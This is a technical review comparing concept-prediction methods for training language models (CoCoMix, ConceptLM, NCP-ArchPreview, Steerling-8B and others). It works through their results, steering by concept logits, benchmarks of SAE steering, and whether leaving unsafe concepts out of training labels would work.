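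The language model Pythia-1B learned basic grammar very early. Its accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects rose from chance (about 50%) after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion. If CoCoMix's models learn at a similar rate, they acquire this kind of grammar in the first 2% of a 200-billion-token run, so labels for it could save very little training overall.

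Other features took longer. After 1 billion tokens, the features that mattered for the grammar task included detectors for word pieces such as "-ists". A feature for plural nouns that refer to people had appeared by 4 billion tokens, and one for nouns formed from verbs by 286 billion. In another of the models, OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the hidden states kept changing up to 3 trillion. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models gradually build more abstract features from specific ones. CoCoMix is more promising for this part of training, because a label from a fully trained GPT-2 could introduce an abstract feature long before the new model would learn it.

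This is still untested. Tack and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy during training, but not when the models acquired particular features. A crosscoder trained on checkpoints from an ordinary model and a CoCoMix model could show whether the same concepts appear earlier in the CoCoMix model, and whether the gain is largest for the late, abstract ones.

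## Other sources of concept targets

CoCoMix needs GPT-2 and an SAE to make its labels, and Tack and colleagues leave learning concepts without a reference model to future work. Other researchers have since tried several ways to do this. Their methods differ in where the concepts come from, how many tokens each concept covers, whether it has a name, whether the model can predict the next token without it, and how much computation the method needs.

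### Learning a vocabulary of concepts during training

ConceptLM, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, builds its concepts from its own hidden states, one for each group of four tokens.

If each word in "tickets are sold on the website from Monday" is one token, the first group is "tickets are sold on" and the second is "the website from Monday". ConceptLM averages the four hidden states in each group. With a hidden width of four, the average for the second group might be (0.9, 1.2, 2.1, −0.8).

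Vector quantization replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. A single codebook would need very many entries to cover everything that four tokens can express. ConceptLM therefore cuts each vector into segments and quantizes each segment with its own small codebook, a method called product quantization. In the example, each half of the vector has a codebook with three entries.

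| Entry | Codebook for the first half | Codebook for the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, −2) | (−1, −1) |

The nearest entries are (1, 1) and (2, −1), so the quantized concept is (1, 1, 2, −1). Six stored entries give nine possible concepts. The smallest GPT-2-style ConceptLM has 12 codebooks with 64 entries each, which gives 64¹², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, possible concepts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has only about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences.

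ConceptLM's codebooks are therefore large enough to give every four-token sequence its own concept, so their size doesn't force similar phrases to share one. If the concepts are more abstract than tokens, the averaging and the training must be the reason.

In early experiments, the codebooks often collapsed, with most averages assigned to a few entries, much as SAE entries can die during training. Liu and colleagues prevented this by passing the entries through a small two-layer network, after which the model used nearly all of them.

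### Predicting the next group of tokens

A concept module, which has two transformer layers in ConceptLM, reads the averages of the groups so far and predicts the average of the next one. For each segment, it assigns a weight to every codebook entry and predicts the weighted sum.

Suppose the module's input is "tickets are sold on" and it gives the entries in the first codebook weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The predicted first half is 0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, −2) = (0.5, 0.5). With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second codebook, the predicted second half is (1.1, −0.4). The loss is 1.81, the squared distance between this prediction and the true average, (0.9, 1.2, 2.1, −0.8).

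The target is the average itself, not its nearest codebook entries. The codebooks only restrict the form of the prediction, so ConceptLM's concepts are less discrete than the paper's title suggests. The loss is also squared, so if the text might continue with either "the website from Monday" or "the day of travel", the best prediction is a vector between the two averages. CoCoMix's concept head can instead give high scores to the concepts for both continuations.

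The layers above the concept module add the predicted concept to the hidden states. The timing matters, because the model can compute the average for "tickets are sold on" only after it has read "on". From there, it can use the prediction for the second group:

| Last token read | Token to predict | Concept added |
|---|---|---|
| tickets, are, sold | are, sold, on | None |
| on, the, website, from | the, website, from, Monday | Prediction for the second group |
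| Monday | Next token | Prediction for the third group |

Without this shift, the model could receive a concept computed from the token it has to predict. The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper would eventually cause this leak, because it moves to a new concept after every three tokens instead of four. The three-token spacing is almost certainly a misprint, since their text describes repeating each concept four times. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report*, which describes a larger model from many of the same researchers, gives the formula with the correct spacing.

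Both models train with three losses added together.

| Loss | What it compares | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | The model's probabilities with the true next token | The token layers and the concept module |
| Next-concept loss | The predicted average with the true one | The concept module and the layers below it |
| Codebook loss | Each average with its nearest entries | The codebook entries |

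The larger model, NCP-ArchPreview, blocks the gradient from the next-concept loss into its target. Otherwise, the lower layers could reduce this loss by making all the averages alike, which would make them easy to predict but useless. Liu and colleagues' formula for ConceptLM has no such block, so the next-token loss has to keep the hidden states informative.

### How much the concepts add

Liu and colleagues compared ConceptLM with ordinary models, ordinary models with two extra layers, and ContextLM, an earlier design that also processes groups of tokens but has no codebooks or concept loss. The table gives perplexity on held-out OpenWebText after training on 8 billion tokens.

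| Model size | Ordinary | Two extra layers | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 22.04 | 21.22 | 20.68 | 20.56 |
| 355 million | 17.97 | 17.67 | 17.03 | 16.81 |
| 774 million | 16.01 | 15.89 | 15.41 | 15.20 |
| 1.5 billion | 14.99 | 14.94 | 14.60 | 14.40 |

ConceptLM has the lowest perplexity at every size, but its improvement over the ordinary model shrinks from 6.7% to 3.9% as the models grow. ContextLM gets between two thirds and nine tenths of that improvement without predicting explicit concepts. The codebooks and the concept loss lower perplexity by a further 0.6% to 1.4%.

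Another experiment supports this. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 160 million parameters on 30 billion tokens using all three losses, then trained the same architecture with only the next-token loss. Both models had a perplexity of 12.64 on OpenWebText. Using all three losses raised average accuracy on nine tests from 39.6% to 40.3%, but more than a quarter of that rise came from WinoGrande, where both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. At this size, the layers that process groups of tokens seem to matter more than the targets.

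The authors also trained Pythia-style models (Pythia is another family of open models) on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. ConceptLM lowered perplexity on that text by 18% at 70 million parameters but only 2% at 410 million. These comparisons don't include ordinary models with extra layers, so some of the gain at the smallest size may come from the added parameters. ContextLM did slightly better than ConceptLM at both sizes.

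The largest experiment started from Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained. Liu and colleagues added two concept layers and trained the model on another 9.6 billion tokens. It averaged 47.6% on four tests, compared with 47.2% for a version with two extra ordinary layers, and the paper's introduction reports this 0.4-point gain. But the original model scored 47.5% after the same additional training with no new layers. New layers are hard to fit into a trained model, and the extra ordinary layers seem to have done slight harm, so the result is little evidence of whether concepts help at this scale.

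The concept layers were at least cheap. By the paper's own formula, they add about 1.3% to the original Llama model's computation.

### A test with 5.73 trillion tokens

NCP-ArchPreview (September 2026) applies the same idea to a model with 8.94 billion parameters. The model is based on the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and adds an eight-layer concept module between the lower 16 layers and the upper 16. It still groups tokens in fours, and it has 32 codebooks with 128 entries each.

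Trained on the same 5.73 trillion tokens as OLMo-3-7B, it reached that model's final training loss after 51.3% of the data. Its own final loss was 0.091 lower, a much larger gain than the 0.028 that CoCoMix's largest model achieved after 20 billion tokens.

Three differences between the models complicate this comparison. NCP-ArchPreview has 40 layers' worth of weights where OLMo-3-7B has 32, and does about 6% more computation per token. It also has extra connections, unrelated to concepts, that let each layer directly use the outputs of many earlier layers. And it was trained with Muon, a method for updating weights. If the released OLMo-3-7B was trained with a different method, some of the gap comes from that.

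The developers ran controlled comparisons over the first 200 billion tokens, using the same training recipe for every model. NCP-ArchPreview did clearly better than an ordinary model that used the same amount of computation. It nearly matched an ordinary model with the same number of parameters while using 85% as much computation. These comparisons cover only the first 3.5% of the full run, so they don't show whether the full run's large gap would remain under the same controls.

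A smaller experiment gives a better estimate of what concepts contribute. The developers trained models of about 3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and also gave the ordinary model the extra connections. The table shows the average next-token loss over the whole run.

| Model | Loss | Computation compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the extra connections | 2.3805 | Same |
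| The same, also predicting the token after next | 2.3739 | 15.6% more |
| With the concept module and concept loss | 2.3707 | 0.6% less |
| With both | 2.3664 | 15.0% more |

The concept module and its loss lowered the next-token loss by 0.0098, or about 1% in perplexity, without extra computation. This version has about 19% more weights in its layers for the same computation, because its four concept layers process only a quarter of the positions. Predicting a second token helped less and required far more computation.

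The extra connections seem to help more than the concepts do. In a model with 1 billion parameters, also trained on 150 billion tokens, they lowered the loss by 0.032. That figure comes from the end of training at a different model size, so it is only roughly comparable to the figure for concepts. The report claims that the new design uses computation 1.74 times as efficiently as OLMo-3 when each has the best model size and token count for the amount of computation used. This comparison covers the whole design, including the connections, so it doesn't measure the benefit of concept prediction alone.

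Scores on other tasks improved less consistently than the training loss. After the main run, NCP-ArchPreview averaged 2.45 points more than OLMo-3-7B across the benchmarks, including 6.0 points more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After training on another 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, its average lead had shrunk to 0.59 points, and it had fallen behind on writing code.

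### What unnamed concepts are useful for

The concepts in ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview have no names. A concept in the larger model is a set of 32 weightings over codebook entries, and the entries have no descriptions. A person can't read such a concept as they might read an SAE entry for website addresses.

The concepts can also be used to adapt NCP-ArchPreview to new subjects, by training only its codebooks and the layers that predict the weights of their entries, about 17 million parameters. The table compares this with updating all 8.9 billion parameters and with LoRA, a common method that freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices, here also with 17 million parameters. The first three columns of results show the change on tests of the new subject, in percentage points, and the last three show the change on general tests.

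| Subject | Concept parts | LoRA | All weights | General tests: concept parts | General tests: LoRA | General tests: all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +2.65 | +1.34 | −1.61 | −0.42 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Mathematics | +4.27 | +3.15 | +6.16 | +0.39 | −0.42 | −0.97 |
| Factual knowledge | +9.19 | +17.48 | +18.00 | +0.03 | −0.14 | −0.29 |

Training the concept parts did better than LoRA on code and mathematics but much worse on facts. The developers suggest that the model stores facts in the ordinary layers, which this method doesn't change.

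They describe the result as a new way to adapt a model through its concept vocabulary, but the vocabulary is a small part of what they trained. The 32 codebooks hold about 0.5 million parameters (32 × 128 × 128). The other 16.8 million are in the prediction layers, which turn a hidden state of width 4,096 into weights for the codebook entries. Most of the adaptation may have been learning to predict existing concepts differently.

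The developers also tested whether the concepts help to predict several tokens at once. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, accepting those that match its own predictions. Giving the small model the concept module's latest output raised the average number of tokens accepted per round from 5.93 to 6.18. The small model already had access to the large model's hidden states, so the module's output added useful information that the small model hadn't extracted from them. The gain was largest on code (7.6% on one test) and smaller on mathematics.

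### Concepts named before training

Guide Labs took the opposite approach with Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company wrote a list of named concepts before training and labelled the training text with them. Everything reported about the model comes from Guide Labs.

Guide Labs rejected SAE features as a source of labels because nothing makes them correspond to ideas that a person would recognise. Its paper also cites Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that SAEs trained from different random starts learn different features, and that random SAEs did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. If these findings also hold for the GPT-2 SAE used in CoCoMix, labels from an SAE with random directions might work nearly as well as CoCoMix's labels. This is one of the controls that Tack and colleagues didn't run.

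The labelling took three stages:

1. Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens, or 256 for code and mathematics. A language model wrote about 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, such as "gaming" or "neutral tone".
2. A clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs dropped about 17,000 incoherent groups, had a language model name the others, and merged near-duplicates. This left over 33,000 concepts.
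3. A smaller model learned from 2.3 million chunks to assign the concepts to any text, and then labelled the whole corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 labels, including about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to AI alignment. Its similarity in size to CoCoMix's SAE, which has 32,768 entries, is a coincidence.

Guide Labs checked the names by showing people the words most strongly associated with a concept and asking them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well various names fitted. The raters didn't know where the names came from. The model-written names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the name of a different but similar concept 2.72. This is good evidence that the names suit the groups of words, but the ratings don't test whether the trained model uses its internal entry for "web technology" to represent web technology.

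The labels on the training text are less reliable than the names. A language model rated each label's relevance to its chunk, again from 1 to 5. Labels taken directly from the clustered tags averaged 3.50, but those the smaller model predicted for new text averaged 2.94. The smaller model learned from positive examples alone, because a missing tag doesn't mean the concept is absent.

A chunk label covers far more text than a CoCoMix label. If every token in a chunk shares the chunk's labels, the labels at "tickets" can reflect what the passage discusses a hundred tokens later. Such labels could encourage the model to represent the general subject, but they help little in predicting the next word.

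### Forcing the prediction through the concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden tokens instead of only predicting the next one. Its concept layer is between the last transformer layer and the output, whereas CoCoMix's concept head is in the lower half of the model. The score for each possible output token is the sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder.

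| Source | Contribution to the logit of "website" |
|---|---|
| Web technology | +1.4 |
| Ticket sales | +0.9 |
| Unnamed concepts | +0.5 |
| Remainder | +0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 |

In this invented example, removing "web technology" lowers the logit from 3.0 to exactly 1.6. Guide Labs uses this exact relationship between concepts and logits to steer the model's output. CoCoMix doesn't guarantee such an exact change, because several more layers process its concept vectors together with the hidden states.

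But exact arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a concept's name is accurate. The paper gives the example of an entry called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing it would change the logit by exactly the predicted amount, but the name wouldn't fully describe what was removed. The unnamed concepts and the remainder could also come to account for most of the prediction, so Guide Labs adds training losses that discourage this.

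CoCoMix is meant to learn faster than an ordinary model, but Guide Labs claims only that the named concepts in Steerling-8B do little harm to performance. It trained models with and without a concept layer, both as diffusion models and as ordinary next-token predictors, across a thousandfold range of computation. The concept layer shifted the compute-optimal scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount. The paper concludes that the harm doesn't grow with scale, and reports that the concepts became easier to predict and matched their names more closely.

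A fixed shift in an exponent produces a percentage change that grows with scale. If an exponent changes by 0.01, the quantity it describes changes by about 7% over a thousandfold increase in computation. If these exponents govern the best model size and token count for a given budget, the loss may change very little. But a fixed offset alone doesn't show that the penalty wouldn't grow with model size.

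The full-size evidence is less direct. Guide Labs used its small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss and came within 0.11 of the actual value. That error is small for an extrapolation, but it is about four times the loss improvement that CoCoMix reports at its largest size, so the prediction can't reveal whether the concept layer raises loss by as much as CoCoMix lowers it. Steerling-8B also scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This shows that the model is usable, but it doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance because the other models used different data and training methods.

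The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and Guide Labs estimates that the share would fall below 1% in the largest models. These figures exclude the work of tagging 44 million chunks with a language model and labelling 1.5 trillion tokens. Developers could reuse those labels for other models, however.

### Changing the tokens or the hidden states instead

Concept training can use sets of interchangeable tokens instead of a separate list of concepts, as Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) do. The simplest such loss uses the combined probability of all the tokens in a set.

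Suppose the next word is "website" and the model gives "website" a probability of 0.30, "site" 0.20 and "page" 0.10. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.20. If the three words form a set, the set loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Ordinary training lowers the logit of "site" because it wasn't the word in the text, while the set loss raises it.

This addresses a weakness of next-token prediction, which treats a near-synonym as just as wrong as an unrelated word. But a loss based only on the set would never teach the model when to prefer "website" to "site", because it raises both in proportion to their current probabilities, so training would still need some of the ordinary loss. The sets also depend on context, since "site" can replace "website" after "tickets are sold on the" but not after "the workers arrived at the building". This method needs no extra layers, but it gives the model no concept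 vector that a person could inspect or change.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) changes the model but not the training target. It applies TopK inside chosen layers, so the hidden state has only a few nonzero entries and can itself serve as a list of concepts. Without a separate SAE, there is no reconstruction error between the concepts and what the model computes.

This method gives a shorter list of concepts because the list can't be longer than the hidden state, which has 2,048 numbers in the largest CoCoMix model. A hidden state with 32,768 numbers would need about 13 billion weights (12 × 32,768²) in every layer. As with an SAE, the entries have no names until someone examines the texts that activate them. The model still learns only from the next token, so it gets no extra information that might speed up learning.

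### The methods compared

None of these newer methods takes its training targets from an SAE. The table compares them with CoCoMix.

| Method | Who supplies the concepts | Tokens covered by one concept | Named? | Can the model predict the next token without it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoMix | GPT-2 and its SAE | 1 | A few, after training | Yes, from the hidden states | 1.17 to 1.67 times the computation per token, plus the labels |
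| ConceptLM | The model itself, during training | 4 | No | Yes, but the layers above receive only the sum of hidden state and concept | Two extra layers that process a quarter of the positions |
| NCP-ArchPreview | The model itself, during training | 4 | No | Yes, on the same terms as ConceptLM | 25% more weights in the layers and about 6% more computation |
| Steerling-8B | Language models that tag and label the text | A chunk, usually about 150 | Yes, before training | Only through unnamed concepts and a remainder | 4% of the parameters, plus labelling 1.5 trillion tokens |
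| Sets of interchangeable tokens | Whoever builds the sets | 1 | The tokens serve as the name | Yes, since the concept is only a training target | Building the sets |
| TopK language models | The model itself, during training | 1 | Only after someone examines them | No, because the sparse hidden state carries the prediction | No more concepts than the hidden state has numbers |

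## Steering text by changing the predicted concepts

Steering means changing a value inside a model while it generates text, to push the text in a chosen direction. In CoCoMix, that value is the concept head's logit for a concept. Tack and colleagues list steerability as one of the method's main advantages, but they support this with only a few sample outputs. Measurements of steering have to come from other work on SAE features and from Steerling-8B, a model whose concepts Guide Labs named before training.

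### Multiplying one concept's logit

To steer the text, a user multiplies one concept's logit by a constant between −10 and 10 and leaves the other 32,767 logits unchanged. TopK then keeps the highest logits, W turns them into a concept vector, and the upper layers use that vector to predict the next token. The multiplication is repeated at each new token, and later predictions can also use the steered vectors from earlier positions.

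TopK makes the result depend on the size and sign of the original logit. The earlier example had five concepts with logits (2.0, 0.5, 1.2, −1.0, 0.1), and TopK keeps two of them.

| Concept steered | Original logit | Multiplier | New logit | Concepts that TopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 1 (2.0) and 3 (1.2) |
| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 20 | 1 (20) and 3 (1.2) |
| 1 | 2.0 | −10 | −20 | 3 (1.2) and 2 (0.5) |
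| 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 (5) and 1 (2.0) |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 (2.0) and 3 (1.2) |
| 4 | −1.0 | 10 | −10 | 1 (2.0) and 3 (1.2) |
| 4 | −1.0 | −10 | 10 | 4 (10) and 1 (2.0) |

These results follow from Equation 3 if the code multiplies before TopK, as the paper's description implies. Tack and colleagues don't discuss them.

Multiplying concept 1, which is likely, by −10 removes it from the concept vector, just as multiplying it by zero would. Multiplying concept 4, which is unlikely, by 10 has no effect, but multiplying it by −10 makes it the strongest concept in the vector. Using −10 to keep a subject out of the text could therefore introduce it.

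The concept loss also doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. If the trained model's highest logits were negative, multiplying one of them by 10 would remove a concept the user wanted to amplify. Setting the logit to a fixed high value would avoid all these problems.

Amplifying a concept changes both the direction and the length of the concept vector. With the columns of W from the earlier example, multiplying concept 1 by 10 changes the vector from (2.7, 1.2) to (20.7, 1.2), which is seven times as long and points almost entirely along concept 1's column. Layers in GPT-2's design rescale each vector before using it, so amplification probably works mainly by making the other concepts small in comparison. The token's own hidden state is at a separate position and doesn't change. That may protect fluency, but removing a concept from the concept vector doesn't remove what the hidden state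 contains about it.

### The published examples

Tack and colleagues steered a CoCoMix model with 386 million parameters. For comparison, they raised the value of the same concept in GPT-2's SAE and let GPT-2 continue the text. They used two prompts, "The best platform for buying tickets is the" and "Latent concept modeling is a". The table summarizes the outputs.

| Prompt | Concept | CoCoMix model | GPT-2 |
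|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | None | A ticketing system with fixed prices | An iPhone app |
| Tickets | Website address | Ticketmaster's website | The web address of an online shop |
| Tickets | Dollar | A ticket that costs $25 | A string of dollar prices |
| Tickets | Phone | Buying tickets with an iPhone | Repeated praise of the iPhone |
| Tickets | Month and year | "by the end of the year", then broken sentences | Buying a ticket "for a month or two" |
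| Concept modeling | None | A technique for modelling complex systems | A part of the design process |
| Concept modeling | Month and year | Helping the community "by the end of the year" | A muddled passage about months |
| Concept modeling | Phone | Data in a relational database | Setting up an Android device |
| Concept modeling | Politics and law | White House policy | A law introduced in 2010 |
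| Concept modeling | Aggressive tone | "I'm not sure what is going on here" | "that's what we're talking about here" |

The website example is the clearest, because the unsteered outputs contain no web address and both steered ones do. On a plain reading, the chosen concept is recognisable in six of the eight steered CoCoMix outputs. One of those six, about the month and year, soon becomes incoherent, with fragments such as "ticket by 'ticket - the group".

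The other two are hard to count as successes. Tack and colleagues write that the phone concept carried over to the second prompt, but the output for that prompt is about databases and mentions no phone. GPT-2's output for the same prompt and concept is about Android, so the concept can apply there. The "aggressive tone" output is a puzzled question, and GPT-2's version is hardly more aggressive.

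GPT-2's result for the phone concept with the ticket prompt is weak evidence of steering, since GPT-2 mentioned an iPhone app before any steering. Across the eight pairs, the intended concept appears in GPT-2's text at least as often as in the CoCoMix model's. GPT-2 had ordinary training, and OpenAI fitted the SAE afterwards, so these examples don't show that CoCoMix makes a model easier to steer. To test that, one could fit an SAE to an ordinary model with 386 million parameters, then steer both it and the CoCoMix model.

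The examples show that changing one concept's logit can move GPT-2's text towards that concept's meaning for at least some concepts, but they don't establish whether concepts generally keep their meaning in the new model. Tack and colleagues don't report how they chose the concepts or how many others they tried. They also give no measure of fluency or unwanted changes, and they don't compare steering with adding words to the prompt.

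### How well SAE features steer other models

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares steering methods, subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe how it works. A model answers ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it towards a concept such as baseball. A second language model then scores each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept.

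The benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give zero, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A steered answer that talks about baseball but ignores the question therefore scores zero. The month-and-year output for tickets would probably score badly too, even though it contains the concept.

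Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark treated SAEs unfairly, partly because it relied on feature labels from Neuronpedia that a language model had written. They relabelled the features of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model tuned to follow instructions. Their labels came from the tags users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites.

A feature counts as detecting a tag, such as "baseball", in a post if it is active on more than a set share of the post's tokens. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to tags by how well these detections agreed with the users' tags, and dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts. They then kept features that passed a test of their influence on the output and took the 50 best matches from each site.

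They steered by setting a feature to a fixed value at every token. The SAE reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, so they added back the difference between the real hidden state and the reconstruction to limit the damage. They tried 20 strengths for each feature, with 20 instructions at each strength, and chose the best strength using different instructions from those used for scoring. The original benchmark used one strength for all features.

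With these changes, SAE steering on several of the sites roughly matched the benchmark's reference score for LoRA but still did worse than prompting. The gap to prompting mostly closed on the concept score alone, so much of the remaining gap came from worse fluency or from answers that followed the instruction less closely. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think it is of limited use in a finished product.

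They also steered 100 random features using the features' original Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were close to the benchmark's poor results. The better scores therefore come from features selected with labelled data. Tack and colleagues also selected their examples, but they give no score for the concepts they left out. Steering 100 random CoCoMix concepts would be a more informative test than eight chosen outputs.

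The language model that scored the answers was unreliable. Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where it gave a concept score of 0 to text that was about the target subject. A group of Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than the model on some measures, but the trial was too small to show whether the scoring favoured one method.

Prompting is also an unusually strong alternative to steering for Gemma 2 9B, because its developers trained it to follow instructions. The CoCoMix models only continue text, so an instruction to write about websites might have little effect on them. A fairer comparison would be to put a few sentences about websites before the ticket prompt and check whether the unsteered model mentions a website as often as the steered model does.

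Steering methods also need to be compared at the same strength. Using the same multiplier for each doesn't ensure this, because a multiplier of 10 can transform the output at one token and do nothing at the next. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) adjusted each method until it changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

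They tested eight models, including GPT-2 small, the size of CoCoMix's reference model. They steered the models by changing many features at once in every layer, using the average difference in feature values between positive and negative sentences. With a TopK SAE, this shifted the probability that a classifier gave to positive sentiment by 0.138 on average over 50-token continuations. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the shift was 0.156.

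Kaneko and colleagues' method, which trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next, shifted sentiment by 0.167 in GPT-2 small and 0.186 in GPT-2 medium. These results show that sparse features can steer models of CoCoMix's size measurably but modestly. They averaged over five training runs, but steered only sentiment and truthfulness in English and left prompting out of the comparison.

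### Suppressing a concept

Suppression has a different risk, since removing one concept can also remove others that share its features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared switching features off completely with weakening them selectively, using five collections of text with known categories, such as news stories about sport, business, science and world affairs.

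The selective method is based on how often each value of a feature occurs in each category. Suppose a feature has a value of 50, which is three times as common in sports stories as in each of the other three categories. If all four categories are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the value comes from a sports story is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. To suppress sport, the method multiplies the value by 1 − 0.5, reducing it to 25. A value that occurs almost only in sports stories would fall almost to zero.

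The table gives averages over the five collections for Gemma 2 2B. Selectivity is the fall in accuracy on the target category minus the average fall on the other categories, in percentage points. The researchers suppressed either features from an SAE with 65,000 entries or the numbers in the model's hidden state.

| What they suppressed | Method | Selectivity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
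| SAE features | Selective weakening | 41 | 0.18 |
| SAE features | Switching off | 28 | 3.8 |
| Hidden-state numbers | Selective weakening | 16 | 0.28 |
| Hidden-state numbers | Switching off | 11 | 18.3 |

Suppression through SAE features was more precise than through the hidden state, but only selective weakening kept the harm to general language ability small. A perplexity rise of 3.8 points is large compared with CoCoMix's improvement on OpenWebText, which was at most 0.6 points after 20 billion training tokens, although the models and texts differ. Fereidouni and colleagues found the same general pattern in a second model, DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy measure tests whether a model recognises categories, so it doesn't show whether the model would stop writing about them.

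In CoCoMix, a multiplier of zero or below corresponds to switching off, although it changes only one concept. A multiplier between zero and one can weaken a concept, but if it is too small, it removes the concept altogether. In the five-concept example, concept 1 has a logit of 2.0 and competes with concept 2 at 0.5, so any multiplier below 0.25 removes concept 1. A selective method would also require the distributions of the trained model's logits in text with and without the concept, which Tack and colleagues don't report.

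Guide Labs found another problem when it subtracted a concept's direction from Steerling-8B's output. This makes tokens with a negative score for the concept more likely. For example, if a publishing concept added 2 to the logit of "ISBN" and subtracted 1 from the logit of "breakpoint", subtracting the concept three times would lower "ISBN" by 6 but raise "breakpoint" by 3. In Guide Labs' own example, subtracting a publishing concept promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem".

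The company's solution subtracts only the positive contributions, so "ISBN" still falls by 6 and "breakpoint" doesn't change. It also pushes the hidden states away from the concept in earlier layers. CoCoMix's TopK step would avoid the side effect on unrelated tokens if the code applies the multiplier before TopK, because a suppressed concept then contributes nothing. A multiplier of −10 applied after TopK would subtract the concept's column and could cause the same problem.

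### Steering scores for Steerling-8B

Guide Labs measured how well Steerling-8B responds to amplification, which Tack and colleagues didn't do for CoCoMix. To amplify a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's learned direction to the hidden states in several layers. It sets the strength for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. The model's last step is simple addition, but the effect on the text isn't exactly predictable because later layers process the changed hidden states.

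The test in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* used 72 random concepts. For each one, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. For the prompted version, Guide Labs put the concept's name and description before the prompt. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

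| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text than prompting did, but the text was worse. Steering lowered quality from 1.108 for unsteered text to 0.972, while prompting raised it to 1.588, perhaps because a description gave the model a clear subject to write about. Guide Labs blames steering for a substantial loss of quality, but most of the gap between the two methods comes from the improvement with prompting.

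About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Guide Labs attributes this to pretraining, which never exposed the model to added concept directions. It therefore used four short phases of mid-training, a further run of 150 billion tokens, to add a concept's direction at tokens labelled with that concept. Two extra losses trained the model to activate the concept there and to favour words typical of it.

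A smaller experiment separates the effect of steering practice from that of the other training. After 10 billion more tokens without the practice, the harmonic mean rose from 1.020 to 1.088. With it, the mean reached 1.189, and scores on five general tests hardly changed. Much of the improvement came from learning to respond to steering. CoCoMix's upper layers weren't trained on tenfold logits either, and similar practice might make its steered text more coherent.

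With steering, the mid-trained model scores 1.148, just below the 1.156 that prompting achieved before mid-training. Guide Labs reports no prompting score for the mid-trained model, which may well respond better to prompts too. So the evidence doesn't show that steering beats prompting, even in a model designed to be steered.

The harmonic mean of averages can also make steering look more reliable than it is. If one text scores 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text does well on both. Taking each text's harmonic mean first and then averaging gives 0. By this stricter measure, steering scored 0.843 out of 2 before mid-training and 0.963 after it.

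### Leaving unsafe concepts out of training

Tack and colleagues suggest leaving unsafe concepts out of the labels but haven't tested this. Suppose the SAE has an entry for poisons, and a training text explains how to make a poison. The developer would drop the poison label wherever the attribution score selects it, but if the next word is "arsenic", the next-token loss still trains the model to predict that word.

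The concept loss has a weight of 0.1 split across four labels, so each label's cross-entropy counts 0.025 times as much as the true next token's. Leaving out the poison label would probably only delay the model's learning about poisons, because ordinary models learn from the same text without any concept labels.

Related labels could also replace the missing one. CoCoMix always uses four labels, so the fifth-ranked concept would move up, and it might be one for chemistry or step-by-step instructions. A developer would have to find every relevant concept among 32,768, and Tack and colleagues don't say what most of them represent.

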